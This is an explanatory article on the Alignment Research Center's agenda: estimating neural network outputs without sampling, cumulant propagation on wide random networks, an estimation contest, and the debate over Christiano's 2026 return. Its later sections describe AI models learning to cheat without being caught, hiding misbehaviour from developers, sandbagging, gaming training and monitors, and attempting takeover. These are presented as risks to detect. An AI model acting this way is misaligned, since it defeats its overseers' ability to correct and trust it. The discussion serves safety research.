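The first version has a loophole. Since someone can choose π after seeing θ, π could just be the sentence "the average output is 0.49". That sentence is short, and G could repeat the number with no error, even though π contains nothing about how the network works.

ARC closed the loophole by giving the network a second input, the context c. The estimator now has to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen c, and π may not depend on which c is chosen. The error condition becomes

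E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions, and no explanation of reasonable length could list all the answers. The explanation has to contain something that helps with most of the questions. The condition applies only on average over c, because some contexts would be unfair. For example, M might run c as a computer program. Someone could then choose a program with a complicated hidden pattern, which π could not explain because π has to be written before anyone chooses c.

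Even this version of the principle only implies that a good explanation exists, and a developer would still have to find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, which pairs every training algorithm T with an explaining algorithm E. E receives the same random choices as T, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data, and has to produce π within a constant multiple of T's running time. The error condition applies on average over both the contexts and the random choices in training. E would run alongside T, and if it takes exactly as long, training costs twice as much, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

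G does not have to check that π is true, because some true explanations have no short proof. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps the one whose average output is furthest from what the network's structure would suggest. An explaining algorithm that watched the search could report that the weights were a rare outlier, but it could not prove this briefly. Without such unverified claims, G's running time would have to grow by a factor of the number of weights, which is in the trillions for the largest networks. ARC doubts that this is feasible. The train-and-explain version would still guarantee accurate estimates on average, but only for explanations that came from E. G might not detect a false explanation from another source.

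### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC first tested the principle on problems with random numbers in place of trained weights. These problems need no explanation π, because they contain no learned structure to describe. They are still relevant to trained networks, because ARC plans to start with an estimate for random weights and update it during training.

In one of these problems, k arrows point in random directions from the centre of an n-dimensional space. Each arrow defines a half-space, which contains every point on the side the arrow points to. The task is to estimate the probability that a random point lies in all k half-spaces, which is also the probability that all k units in a one-layer neural network are active at once.

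Each half-space contains half of all points, so if the arrows are at right angles to one another, the probability is 1/2ᵏ. Other angles change the answer. With two arrows, the probability is 1/4 at 90 degrees, but 1/3 at 60 degrees and 1/6 at 120 degrees. The number of overlaps to consider grows quickly with more arrows, so ARC's algorithm keeps only a simplified description of the region and updates it one arrow at a time:

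1. Start with a function that equals 1 everywhere.
2. Multiply it by a function that equals 1 inside the next half-space and 0 outside.
3. Replace the result with the low-degree polynomial that comes closest to it in squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining half-spaces, then calculate the exact average of the final polynomial.

For two arrows 60 degrees apart, even straight-line polynomials work well. Let u be a point's position along the first arrow, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best straight-line approximation to the first half-space is 0.5 + 0.40u. Multiplying by the second half-space function removes half of all points, and the average of u times that function is about 0.20. The estimate is therefore

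0.5 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.33

which is close to the true value of 1/3.

The allotted time limits the polynomials' degree d to the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, an estimator competing with 10,000 samples can use degree 2, and one competing with a million can use degree 3. Finding the best polynomial by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. The researchers reduced this to roughly 1/ε² by building the polynomials out of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when their inputs are normally distributed.

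ARC then extended the method to random logical formulas. Each formula is a list of conditions like "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", where some of the variables may be negated. The task is to estimate how many settings of the variables satisfy every condition. A random setting satisfies each condition with probability 7/8. If two conditions share no variables, it satisfies both with probability 49/64, or about 77%. But "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or x₄ or x₅" can never both fail, so a random setting satisfies both with probability 75%. An estimator has to account for many small effects like this.

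The permanent was harder. Suppose a grid's rows stand for workers and its columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent of the grid is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. In 2025 ARC listed the permanent among its solved problems, though for grids of 1s and −1s rather than 0s and 1s.

The following May, ARC acknowledged in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that this version is trivial. Each way of assigning the jobs contributes +1 or −1 to the permanent, and these contributions are uncorrelated, so you can match sampling by starting from a guess of zero, as with the Liouville function. ARC's algorithm for grids of 0s and 1s still lagged behind sampling. Its algorithms for half-spaces and for formulas with three variables per condition roughly matched or beat sampling, apart from factors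 that grow very slowly with the size of the problem.

The same post describes a common form for all three problems. Each asks for the average over x of a product

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x)

For half-spaces, x is the random point, cᵢ is an arrow, and F is 1 if the point is on the correct side of the arrow. For formulas, x is a setting of the variables and cᵢ is a condition. For permanents, x is an assignment of jobs to workers, cᵢ is a worker's row, and the permanent is the average multiplied by the number of possible assignments.

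ARC's general method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, as in the half-space algorithm. Because the remaining factors are random draws from a known distribution, one can calculate in advance which features of the partial product will affect the final average most. The simplification keeps as many of these as the budget allows and discards the rest. The most important discarded feature determines the largest possible average squared error.

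ARC has mostly been able to do this calculation when F and the random inputs are highly symmetric, as when arrows are equally likely to point in any direction. Training breaks this kind of symmetry. In 2025 ARC had no solution for half-spaces whose arrows a learning algorithm had chosen, and no general solution even for arrows drawn from an arbitrary normal distribution. A separate method by Winer goes slightly beyond fully random problems, covering some products in which an opponent chooses the sizes of the terms in each factor and only their signs are random.

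### How much the principle promises

ARC can't fully state its conjecture, because it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Without that word, the principle would be trivially true, since random sampling itself satisfies the conditions on running time and error. The published summary of Hilton's 2025 talk, *Low Probability Estimation*, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't serve as one while its key term is undefined. Neyman considered the statement formal enough to guide research because ARC's researchers have strong opinions about which methods count. Those opinions may be enough for judging individual algorithms, but proving or disproving the whole principle would require a definition.

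The error condition is also weak for rare events. In the example with three conditions, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. A million random runs would estimate it with an expected squared error of about 10⁻²⁴. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, so it would easily meet the standard while giving the developer no useful information. It would keep meeting the standard until it was compared with about 10¹⁸ runs, more than anyone could perform.

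Estimates of catastrophic failures therefore have to be much better than the principle requires. ARC hopes they will be, because an estimator that matches sampling on every network must be able to use whatever structure it is given, and trained networks have a lot of structure. The circuit with ten relevant bits shows how this could happen, but ARC has no proof that it would happen in general. An estimator might also match sampling in theory but be slower in practice, because the running-time condition ignores constant factors.

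The principle is most ambitious when M can run any computer program. A single estimator would then have to match sampling for every program, given the right explanation, and would satisfy the principle for all architectures. If the program is random and the estimator gets no explanation, it has to find any structure itself. ARC thinks random recurrent networks would be a good intermediate step. They apply the same weights repeatedly and can in principle carry out any computation.

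ARC's best guess is to write explanations using compression. A network with unusual behaviour should have a shorter description than a typical network of its size, and an estimator given that description might be able to treat whatever remains as random. Winer's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which learned without any data from people. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training determine all of its weights, so a very short program could reproduce it. But running that program would mean repeating the training, so the explanation might also need longer programs that run faster.

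In June 2026 Winer described this part of the agenda as half-baked. ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure that someone points out, and he wrote that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find one.

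## Results on random and small trained networks, 2026

In May 2026 ARC reported an estimator that is more efficient than sampling for neural networks with several wide layers and random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. They started with random weights because every network has them before training.

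The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of deep network. Each of the L hidden layers has n units, which take weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and replace negative sums with zero. A final set of weights turns the last hidden layer's activations into n outputs. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps activations about the same size from layer to layer.

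Most theory of wide random networks fixes an input and averages over all possible weights. Here that average would always be zero, because positive and negative weights are equally likely. Wu and colleagues instead aim to find one particular network's average outputs over all inputs, and those averages depend on the network's exact weights.

### Cumulants

A layer's activations vary with the input, and cumulants are numbers that describe this variation. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants of a normal distribution are zero, so a distribution's higher cumulants measure how far it is from normal. For a single quantity X with mean μ, the third cumulant is E[(X − μ)³], which is positive if X has a long tail on the right.

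Cumulants of several quantities have a general definition. To get the average of a product, one lists every way of dividing the factors into groups, multiplies the cumulants of the groups, and adds up the results. For three quantities,

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

The last term is the three-way relationship that remains after one has accounted for the means and the pairs.

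Cumulant propagation, which ARC first described in 2022, starts from the cumulants of the inputs, up to some maximum order K, and updates them layer by layer to estimate the means of the outputs. With K = 2, it is the covariance propagation described earlier.

### One layer, step by step

The first half of a layer is linear, and for this half the update is exact. If Z is a weighted sum of activations X₁ to Xₙ, its third cumulant is

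κ₃(Z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ wᵢwⱼwₖ κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ)

and the other orders follow the same pattern, with one weight per factor.

This formula also explains why wide networks are easier. If a normally distributed sum has mean 0 and variance 1, replacing its negative values with zero gives an activation with a variance of 0.34 and a third cumulant of 0.33. If the next layer adds up 256 independent activations of this kind with weights of 1/16 each, the variance of the new sum is 256 × (1/16)² × 0.34, which is still 0.34. Its third cumulant is 256 × (1/16)³ × 0.33, or about 0.02, and its fourth cumulant is 1/256 of a single activation's. Sums in wider layers are therefore closer to a normal distribution, so an estimator loses less by ignoring high-order cumulants.

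The second half of the layer replaces negative sums with zero, and here the method has to approximate. It calculates what would happen if each sum Z were a normal variable Y with the same mean and variance, then corrects for the higher cumulants. The first correction to a unit's mean is

E[φ(Z)] ≈ E[φ(Y)] + c₃ × κ₃(Z) / 6

where φ is the activation function and c₃ is a number that depends only on φ and on the mean and variance of Y.

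In the earlier example of two units that are never active together, covariance propagation estimated the average of their sum as 0.824, while the true value is 0.798. The third cumulant of that sum is 0.218 and c₃ is −0.605, so the correction is −0.022. This lowers the estimate to 0.802 and removes most of the error.

Covariances need a similar approximation. Suppose two sums each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.06, which is typical of a layer 256 wide. The simplest formula for the covariance of the two activations multiplies 0.06 by 1/2 for each unit, because each is active half the time. This gives 0.0150, close to the correct value of 0.0153. But for a single unit's variance (its covariance with itself), the same formula gives 0.25 instead of 0.34, and making the network wider does not reduce that error.

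Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate terms in which a unit appears more than once. When K is odd, they also keep one total from the next order up. For K = 1, this means tracking the average variance as well as the means. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

### The two theorems

One run of the network takes about n² multiplications per layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a squared error of ε², so its running time is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove two results about their own method, both with the following conditions:

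- The number of layers stays fixed while the width n grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials.
- The weights are independent and normally distributed with variance 2/n, and the squared error is an average over random choices of them.
- The tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The first theorem states that the basic algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. The second covers a factorised version that takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster than sampling, provided ε² is at most of order 1/n².

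The factorised version gives the same answers but stores the highest-order cumulants more compactly. A layer 256 wide has about 16.8 million third-order cumulants. The factorised algorithm represents them with tables whose size is proportional to 256² (about 65,000), without writing out the full set.

For a network of width n, covariance propagation has a squared error of order 1/n² and a running time of order n³. At width 256, ignoring constant factors, it matches the accuracy of about 65,000 runs of the network in the time taken by 256. Adding the third-order cumulants divides the squared error by n again, and the factorised version still runs in time of order n³. Each further order divides the squared error by n and multiplies the running time by n.

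The theorems cover only polynomials, so they do not apply to the networks in the main experiments, which replace negative values with zero. The researchers believe they could extend the proofs with more work. The fixed depth is a more serious restriction. They conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, whereas the error of sampling does not increase with depth.

### Experiments against sampling

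The researchers tested networks from 4 to 256 units wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

With four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight, the method fell behind sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, and on narrow networks, adding higher orders could make the estimates worse. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard technique that replaces random inputs with more evenly spread ones, improved on plain sampling by a factor of one to ten.

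These comparisons count arithmetic operations, leaving out some duplicate work that the researchers' program does. A cumulant is the same in whatever order the units are listed, but the researchers had not written code to exploit this. The method often takes longer to run than sampling. ARC says it made no serious attempt to optimise the code for real hardware, so the measured times may be a poor guide to what is possible, but nobody can yet use the method to save time.

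### Rare outputs and training

To test rare outputs, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that a unit outputs 1 if its sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The unit's average output is then the probability that its sum is above 3. They compared their third-order method with sampling that used about the same amount of arithmetic, which was enough for 5,695 runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about one in 5,695. The third-order method's typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities as low as about one in 570,000. It also beat every other method they tried until the probabilities approached one in 57 million.

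This is encouraging because the matching sampling principle guarantees very little about rare events. It is also much better than the 2024 result, when the method closest to ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling on small trained transformers. But the problem is easier than it was in 2024. In a wide random network, a sum passes the threshold when many small contributions happen to add up in the same direction, and a few cumulants describe that well. In a trained model, a rare output could come from a mechanism that switches on for one input in a billion, which would barely change the low-order cumulants.

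The estimates are also differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how each one would change if a weight changed slightly. A developer could therefore train a network by gradient descent on the estimate, without any sample inputs, which ARC calls mechanistic training. As with its earlier plans for low probability estimation, ARC hopes this would teach a model to avoid dangerous events that never occurred in training.

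Wu and colleagues tried a small version called mechanistic distillation. They took a random "teacher" network 16 units wide and trained a "student" 8 units wide to reproduce its outputs. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. The researchers suspect that the estimates became less reliable as the student's weights stopped being random. They acknowledge that Fischer and colleagues had already trained small models on such estimates in 2022, using covariance propagation for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. ARC's paper adds the higher orders and the analysis of the errors.

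### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC was confident that others could improve its method, particularly for deeper networks, and set up a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited entrants to estimate the average outputs of random networks by any method, whether "white-box" (using a network's internals) or "black-box" (using only its outputs). ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but said that "we ultimately want the best-performing algorithm".

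An entry is a program that receives a network's weights and returns an estimate for every unit. According to AIcrowd's rules, the ranking depends on the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget that the program used. Shares below a set minimum count as that minimum. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, AIcrowd replaces its estimates for that network with zeros. The budget in each round was equivalent to about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The final ranking uses networks that no entrant has seen.

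| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 0.031 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 0.125 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced $50,000 in prizes and networks four times as deep as in the warm-up. ARC's method is weak on deeper networks, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, this change alone makes the squared error of its third-order method about 500 times smaller.

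Phase 2 offers $100,000 in prizes and accepts submissions until 17 October 2026. According to one participant, the winners will be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when it opened Phase 2, and official Phase 1 results had not appeared by early October.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), is unofficial but is the best available account of Phase 1. He or she used a language model to help digest other entrants' descriptions of their methods. Several of the strongest entrants ran the network on the same set of about 66,000 inputs, which mathematicians designed to cover all directions very evenly. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a fixed set of this kind and reported a score 4.2 times better than plain random sampling. The error was about 2.7 times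 smaller, and the rest of the gain came from using less of the budget.

The set of inputs does not depend on the network, but most of the leading published entries also used the network's internals. A common technique was to run a small batch of inputs, note which units never switched on, and skip those units for the remaining inputs. This isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it assumes that a unit that stayed off in the small batch will stay off for other inputs. Other steps were closer to what ARC wanted. Some entrants calculated the first layer's averages exactly from the weights. Team Puffi ran a cumulant-style estimate through the first layers and used it to correct the sampled answer, which reduced the final error by 17.6%.

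Team Puffi also entered a method that used no sampling and compressed the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers per layer. On a test set of 30 networks, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times higher than the error from the evenly spread inputs.

Nobody outside the contest can yet say how the leading entry works, because its author had not explained it as of 18 August, when jamesrahenry updated the census. The entry then topped the public board with an error about one-fifth that of the best methods of the evenly spread kind. Two entries with far better scores had disappeared from the board when AIcrowd rescored it.

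jamesrahenry also compared a simple sampling-free method with plain sampling at many widths and depths. At Phase 1's width and depth the two were about equally accurate for the same amount of arithmetic. At width 64 sampling overtook the other method before 24 layers, while at width 1,024 it did so only at 48 layers or more. Phase 2's networks, with 16 layers, are well inside the range where the sampling-free method should beat plain sampling, although entrants will be competing against much better forms of sampling.

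The Phase 1 results therefore count against ARC's prediction about which methods would win, at least for narrow and deep networks. They do not refute the matching sampling principle, since entrants may have missed a better mechanistic method. A mechanistic winner in Phase 2 would support the principle less than it might seem to, because the organisers chose networks that suit such methods.

ARC awards a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea in each phase, worth $10,000 in the first and $20,000 in the second. The *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favours mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants, so the winner of this prize need not have the best score.

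ARC also ran the contest as an experiment in using language models for its research. Until recently, few of its core problems had a score that a program could try to improve. ARC encouraged entrants to use language models as much as they liked. One entrant wrote an 82-page report and said he had not edited a line of code himself. Another, who listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author, ran about 90 experiments on a learned component of his estimator. He then found that the component used 61% of the computation and changed the predictions only in the fifth significant figure.

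### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, which proves a statement for the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. The first case is a network with random weights. The inductive step would use a good estimate for a network, and the change that one step of gradient descent makes to its weights, to produce a good estimate for the updated network. ARC expects this step to be much more difficult than the first case and has not yet described an algorithm for it. Because ARC's estimates are approximate, unlike the steps of a mathematical proof, the inductive step would also have to stop small errors from growing over the many updates in a training run.

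For a network with a single hidden layer (two layers of weights), ARC's method gives the average output exactly, whether the weights are random or trained. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of normally distributed inputs, and this sum is itself normal whatever the weights are. The average activation of each unit then follows from the variance of its sum, and the network's average output is a weighted sum of those averages.

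This does not extend very far. With a second hidden layer, the sums are no longer normally distributed, and with learned weights they can be far from it. Even with one hidden layer, the average is not enough to determine how often the output exceeds some threshold, which depends on how all the hidden units vary together. The inputs must also follow a known normal distribution, which photographs and text do not. Wu and colleagues leave learned networks to future work and expect an estimator for them to need information from the training run.

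Specific high-order cumulants that are negligible in a random network can become important in a trained one. A layer 256 wide has about 4.3 billion fourth-order cumulants, too many to track one by one. ARC wants to give the estimator "advice" about which cumulants matter and to update that advice after every training step.

The advice could be a compressed description of the network, which is also ARC's best guess at what form explanations take in general. This description would specify a more structured way of generating random weights, chosen so that the trained network looks like a typical result.

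For example, training might add aᵢbⱼ to the original random weight from unit j to unit i. The layer has 65,536 weights, but the 256 values of a and 256 values of b, 512 numbers in total, fully describe what training added. All the units would then respond to one shared quantity, the sum of the previous layer's activations weighted by b. Their covariances may therefore be much larger than in a random network, and ARC's usual approximations could fail. An estimator given a and b could calculate the layer's behavior for each value of the shared quantity and apply the approximations only to the random remainder.

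ARC doubts that compression will work in quite this form. A network might begin by scrambling its weights with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and then use the scrambled numbers for the rest of its computation. Those numbers could follow a simple pattern even if the weights looked random, so the advice would have to compress the scrambled numbers instead. More generally, the structure that matters might appear only partway through a computation, and ARC has no general rule for where to look.

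### AlgZoo

ARC has also collected trained networks small enough that a person might hope to explain them completely. Its *AlgZoo* presents transformers and recurrent networks that learned to carry out simple algorithmic tasks. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters.

ARC published the AlgZoo models after a debate over whether interpretability researchers should still aim for complete understanding or settle for what is useful now. ARC argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Earlier work tried to fully explain networks that check whether brackets match or do arithmetic with remainders, but ARC thinks the field is not close to explaining the AlgZoo models to the same standard. It expects that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters will have to become easy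 before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions.

The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. The random networks in the May paper have four hidden layers of width 256 and about 328,000 weights each. ARC can estimate their average outputs far more accurately than sampling can with the same amount of arithmetic, so size alone can't explain why a trained network with a few hundred weights is so hard to understand. A random network has no structure to discover beyond its weights' overall statistics and the particular values drawn, whereas training may have arranged a small number of weights in a way that only makes sense once someone has worked out the algorithm.

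At least one reader tried to do so, beginning a comment under the LessWrong post with "Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model". A person's explanation of a small network is useful, but for ARC's purposes someone would still have to turn it into advice that an estimator can use, and then find a way to produce such advice automatically during training.

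## Christiano's return in 2026 and the dispute over the value of the theory

When Christiano returned to ARC in 2026, Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano explains why he passed up other work in AI safety to lead a small theory group. In 2021 he argued that theory was a quick way to find out which methods would fail. He now argues that the methods most researchers rely on could all fail at about the same time, and that someone should have an alternative ready.

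### Methods that could fail together

Christiano claims that today's models are not aligned with what people intend. Penalising a model for cheating may only teach it to try harder not to get caught, and he thinks the evidence of the last few years makes that outcome look more likely. A powerful model that had learned this might escape human control as another way to cheat without being penalised. Since developers would try to notice this and retrain the model, it would also have a reason to keep them from noticing.

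Evan Hubinger of Anthropic takes a more favorable view of present models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he says he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", though he is still very worried about future ones. He and Christiano therefore disagree more about what today's models show than about the danger. Hubinger also wrote before the security incidents of summer 2026.

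In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses at a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Some researchers try to adjust training so that models behave well in new situations, but very capable models might game their training however developers set it up. Others build monitoring and controls, which stop working once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better evaluations and interpretability can reveal that a model is misaligned, but the developer then has to fix it with existing methods, which may no longer work.

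How much this matters depends on whether the failures are linked. Suppose each of three kinds of method has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 2.7%. If they all depended on one fact, such as how easily a model can deceive people, that chance could be close to 30%.

One reader thought ARC's work belonged with other research on how models generalise. Christiano partly agreed, but said that such research usually changes the details of training and then relies on the model behaving well in new situations. ARC, he said, wants to estimate what the model would do in those situations and train on the estimate. If that worked, it should still work when every capable model games its training.

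Another reader doubted that there were any real "existing methods". The reader thought that most alignment work consists of building more training environments vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that the recent security incidents had occurred at similar rates at companies that invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano counts such adjustments as existing methods and thinks they are more likely to help than the reader does. If the reader is right, Christiano's 20–30% estimate is too low, and the case for a backup is stronger than he claims.

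### What to do with extra time

If existing methods break down, governments and companies could slow AI development while researchers look for something else. Christiano expects this to give them months or years, but probably not as many as four, even after dramatic evidence of danger. Meanwhile, immediate threats would take up most people's attention. AI systems would speed up many kinds of work, but their conceptual research might remain "slop", optimised to look good in the short term, and people might be slow to trust AI solutions to unfamiliar problems. He concludes that researchers should do some of the thinking in advance.

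He also sees little reason to wait and learn from the failures. In 2016 he published a guess about what transformative AI would look like, and he thinks it describes the systems of 2026 well. He expects AI to change less before it becomes broadly superhuman than it has in the past ten years. In his view, a model that tries to take over the US government has to be smarter than one that seeks reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but need not differ in any other interesting way.

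This is a good argument for starting early, but it also supports people who prefer experiments. If future systems will closely resemble today's, researchers can learn a lot about them by studying current ones. Christiano largely accepts this. In a footnote, he writes that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding compared with inventing new methods. He now thinks it should be the large majority of alignment work, with "a bit of effort" going to the most promising new methods. This is a clear change, since he founded ARC to look for a new algorithm. It also narrows the dispute. Because ARC is small, the question is whether a handful of people should work this way, and whether ARC should grow as rapidly as he hopes.

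### Two bets

Christiano says ARC's success depends mainly on two bets. The first is ARC's no-coincidence principle, that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely true. Anyone can measure how many randomly generated maths problems OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can predict that number by analysing how the model works. When physicists or mathematicians find a surprising result like this, they nearly always explain it eventually. Christiano believes neural networks are more complex than the systems physicists and mathematicians study, but not different in kind.

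The second bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent now discovers far more complicated behaviour, so perhaps it could find the explanations too, if someone knew how to set up the search. Christiano puts the odds of this at less than 50-50. The history of mathematics is limited evidence, because the patterns people notice may be the ones they are good at explaining, and gradient descent has no such bias.

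He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use it to answer questions that researchers cannot answer by sampling.

A reader asked what use such an explanation would be for a chess program, since nobody could read it. Christiano replied that it should let people calculate how often the program would win from a given position against a known opponent, with less computation than playing the games. If the program had decided to play badly in certain games, its estimated chance of winning them would be lower, although the calculation would never show explicitly that the program was not trying.

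Christiano would use the same approach to detect a takeover attempt. People would ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. The approach doesn't cover a takeover so thorough that no investigation would uncover it. For that case, ARC would need to refer to the causes of what people observe, as in the vault example, and Christiano says he has only part of an answer.

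Another reader asked why a model would not learn to game the explanations instead of the evaluations. Christiano answered that a loss based on mechanisms, unlike one based on behaviour, could penalise the reasoning that would make a model act badly later. He added that ARC would still have to check the method against a model scheming to get a low loss. His answer explains why an honest model and a scheming one could receive different losses, but not how the search for explanations would stay reliable if training rewarded the model for defeating it.

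### From 20% to 19.6%

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", and gives the example of a fall from 20% to 19.6%. That is a relative reduction of 2% and an absolute reduction of 0.4 percentage points, or a 1 in 250 chance that the work prevents a takeover.

He doesn't show how he gets from 10% to this figure, but one can check whether the numbers fit. If the whole benefit came from achieving the ambitious goals, then

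0.10 × reduction in risk = 0.4 points

so success would have to lower the risk by 4 points, from 20% to 16%. However, some of that 10% might come about even if ARC did nothing now. Suppose its present work raises the chance of success from 5% to 10%. Success would then have to lower the risk by 8 points, from 20% to 12%. That is consistent with his view that success would cut the risk "by a lot", and he also counts some smaller ways in which ARC might help.

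The estimate depends directly on the chance of success. Someone who otherwise agreed with Christiano but thought ARC's work added half a percentage point to that chance, instead of five, would get a reduction of 0.04 points. Christiano presents ARC as one gamble that belongs in a larger set. If ten independent projects each had a 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time.

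Matolcsi rejects the gamble because he puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about 0%, not at some small positive number. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he writes that the stakes are so high that if he raised his estimate only out of fear of overconfidence, he would have to go back to work at ARC. He prefers to trust his own judgement of the plan. He compares ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another builds the approach road in New York. The Liverpool team represents the work on tiny networks, and the New York team represents the work on how to use explanations whose form nobody knows.

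He still thinks there is a decent chance that the work will produce a useful technique. His example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's activations into simpler features, which came out of interpretability research with larger aims. If that happens, he thinks people should judge ARC by the same standards as other interpretability groups and not mark it down for having had a bigger plan. But he considers the hope of by-products a weak reason to choose a project, and believes ARC's staff would do something else if they shared his pessimism.

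### The case for working on something else

When a reader asked about his 20–30% figure, Christiano said that in the other 70–80% of cases existing methods could work in principle, but a takeover could still happen because developers apply them badly. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, and said that reducing this risk should be the default choice for a technical person.

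Suppose, using invented numbers, that existing methods break down in 25% of cases, and that a takeover follows in 40% of those cases and 13% of the rest. Each group then contributes about 10 points to a total risk of 20%. Half of the risk would be in cases where researchers need to use existing methods better, not develop new theory. A person who improves monitoring at an AI company works directly on that half and can usually find out within months whether the improvement helps.

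Several interpretability researchers have turned to more pragmatic work. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once thought his field had a low chance of an enormous success, much as Christiano now thinks of ARC. By 2025 Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and regarded interpretability as one useful tool among many. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Christiano says he understands why people want to do something more pragmatic. He considers ambitious interpretability the approach most similar to ARC's, but thinks ARC is significantly more likely to succeed.

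Ordinary interpretability has produced results that people can use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods for steering a model's outputs and for adding, changing or removing facts it has learned. But it also lists basic open questions, including what it means to understand a network mechanistically and whether a behaviour should have only one correct explanation. ARC lacks a definition of "mechanistic" too, but it can at least compare an estimate with the true answer and with the accuracy of sampling. ARC therefore has a better test of whether an explanation is good enough, but so far it has successful explanations for fewer networks.

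Another reply to Christiano's post questions whether the test measures the right thing. Its author argues that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, their purposes and the circumstances, so no analysis of the weights can determine which differences matter. For example, an employee who departs from a manager's instructions may be disobedient, or may have understood what the manager would have wanted. The author accepts that explanations could help establish narrower facts, such as whether a system concealed information or used data it should not have accessed. The objection is fair as a limit on what an estimator can do by itself. ARC agrees that somebody has to say what the model should be aligned to, but has mostly put off that question.

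Christiano did not mention one possible downside in his estimate. One reader pointed out that if ARC could find compact explanations of how models perform difficult tasks, developers might use them to build equally capable models more cheaply.

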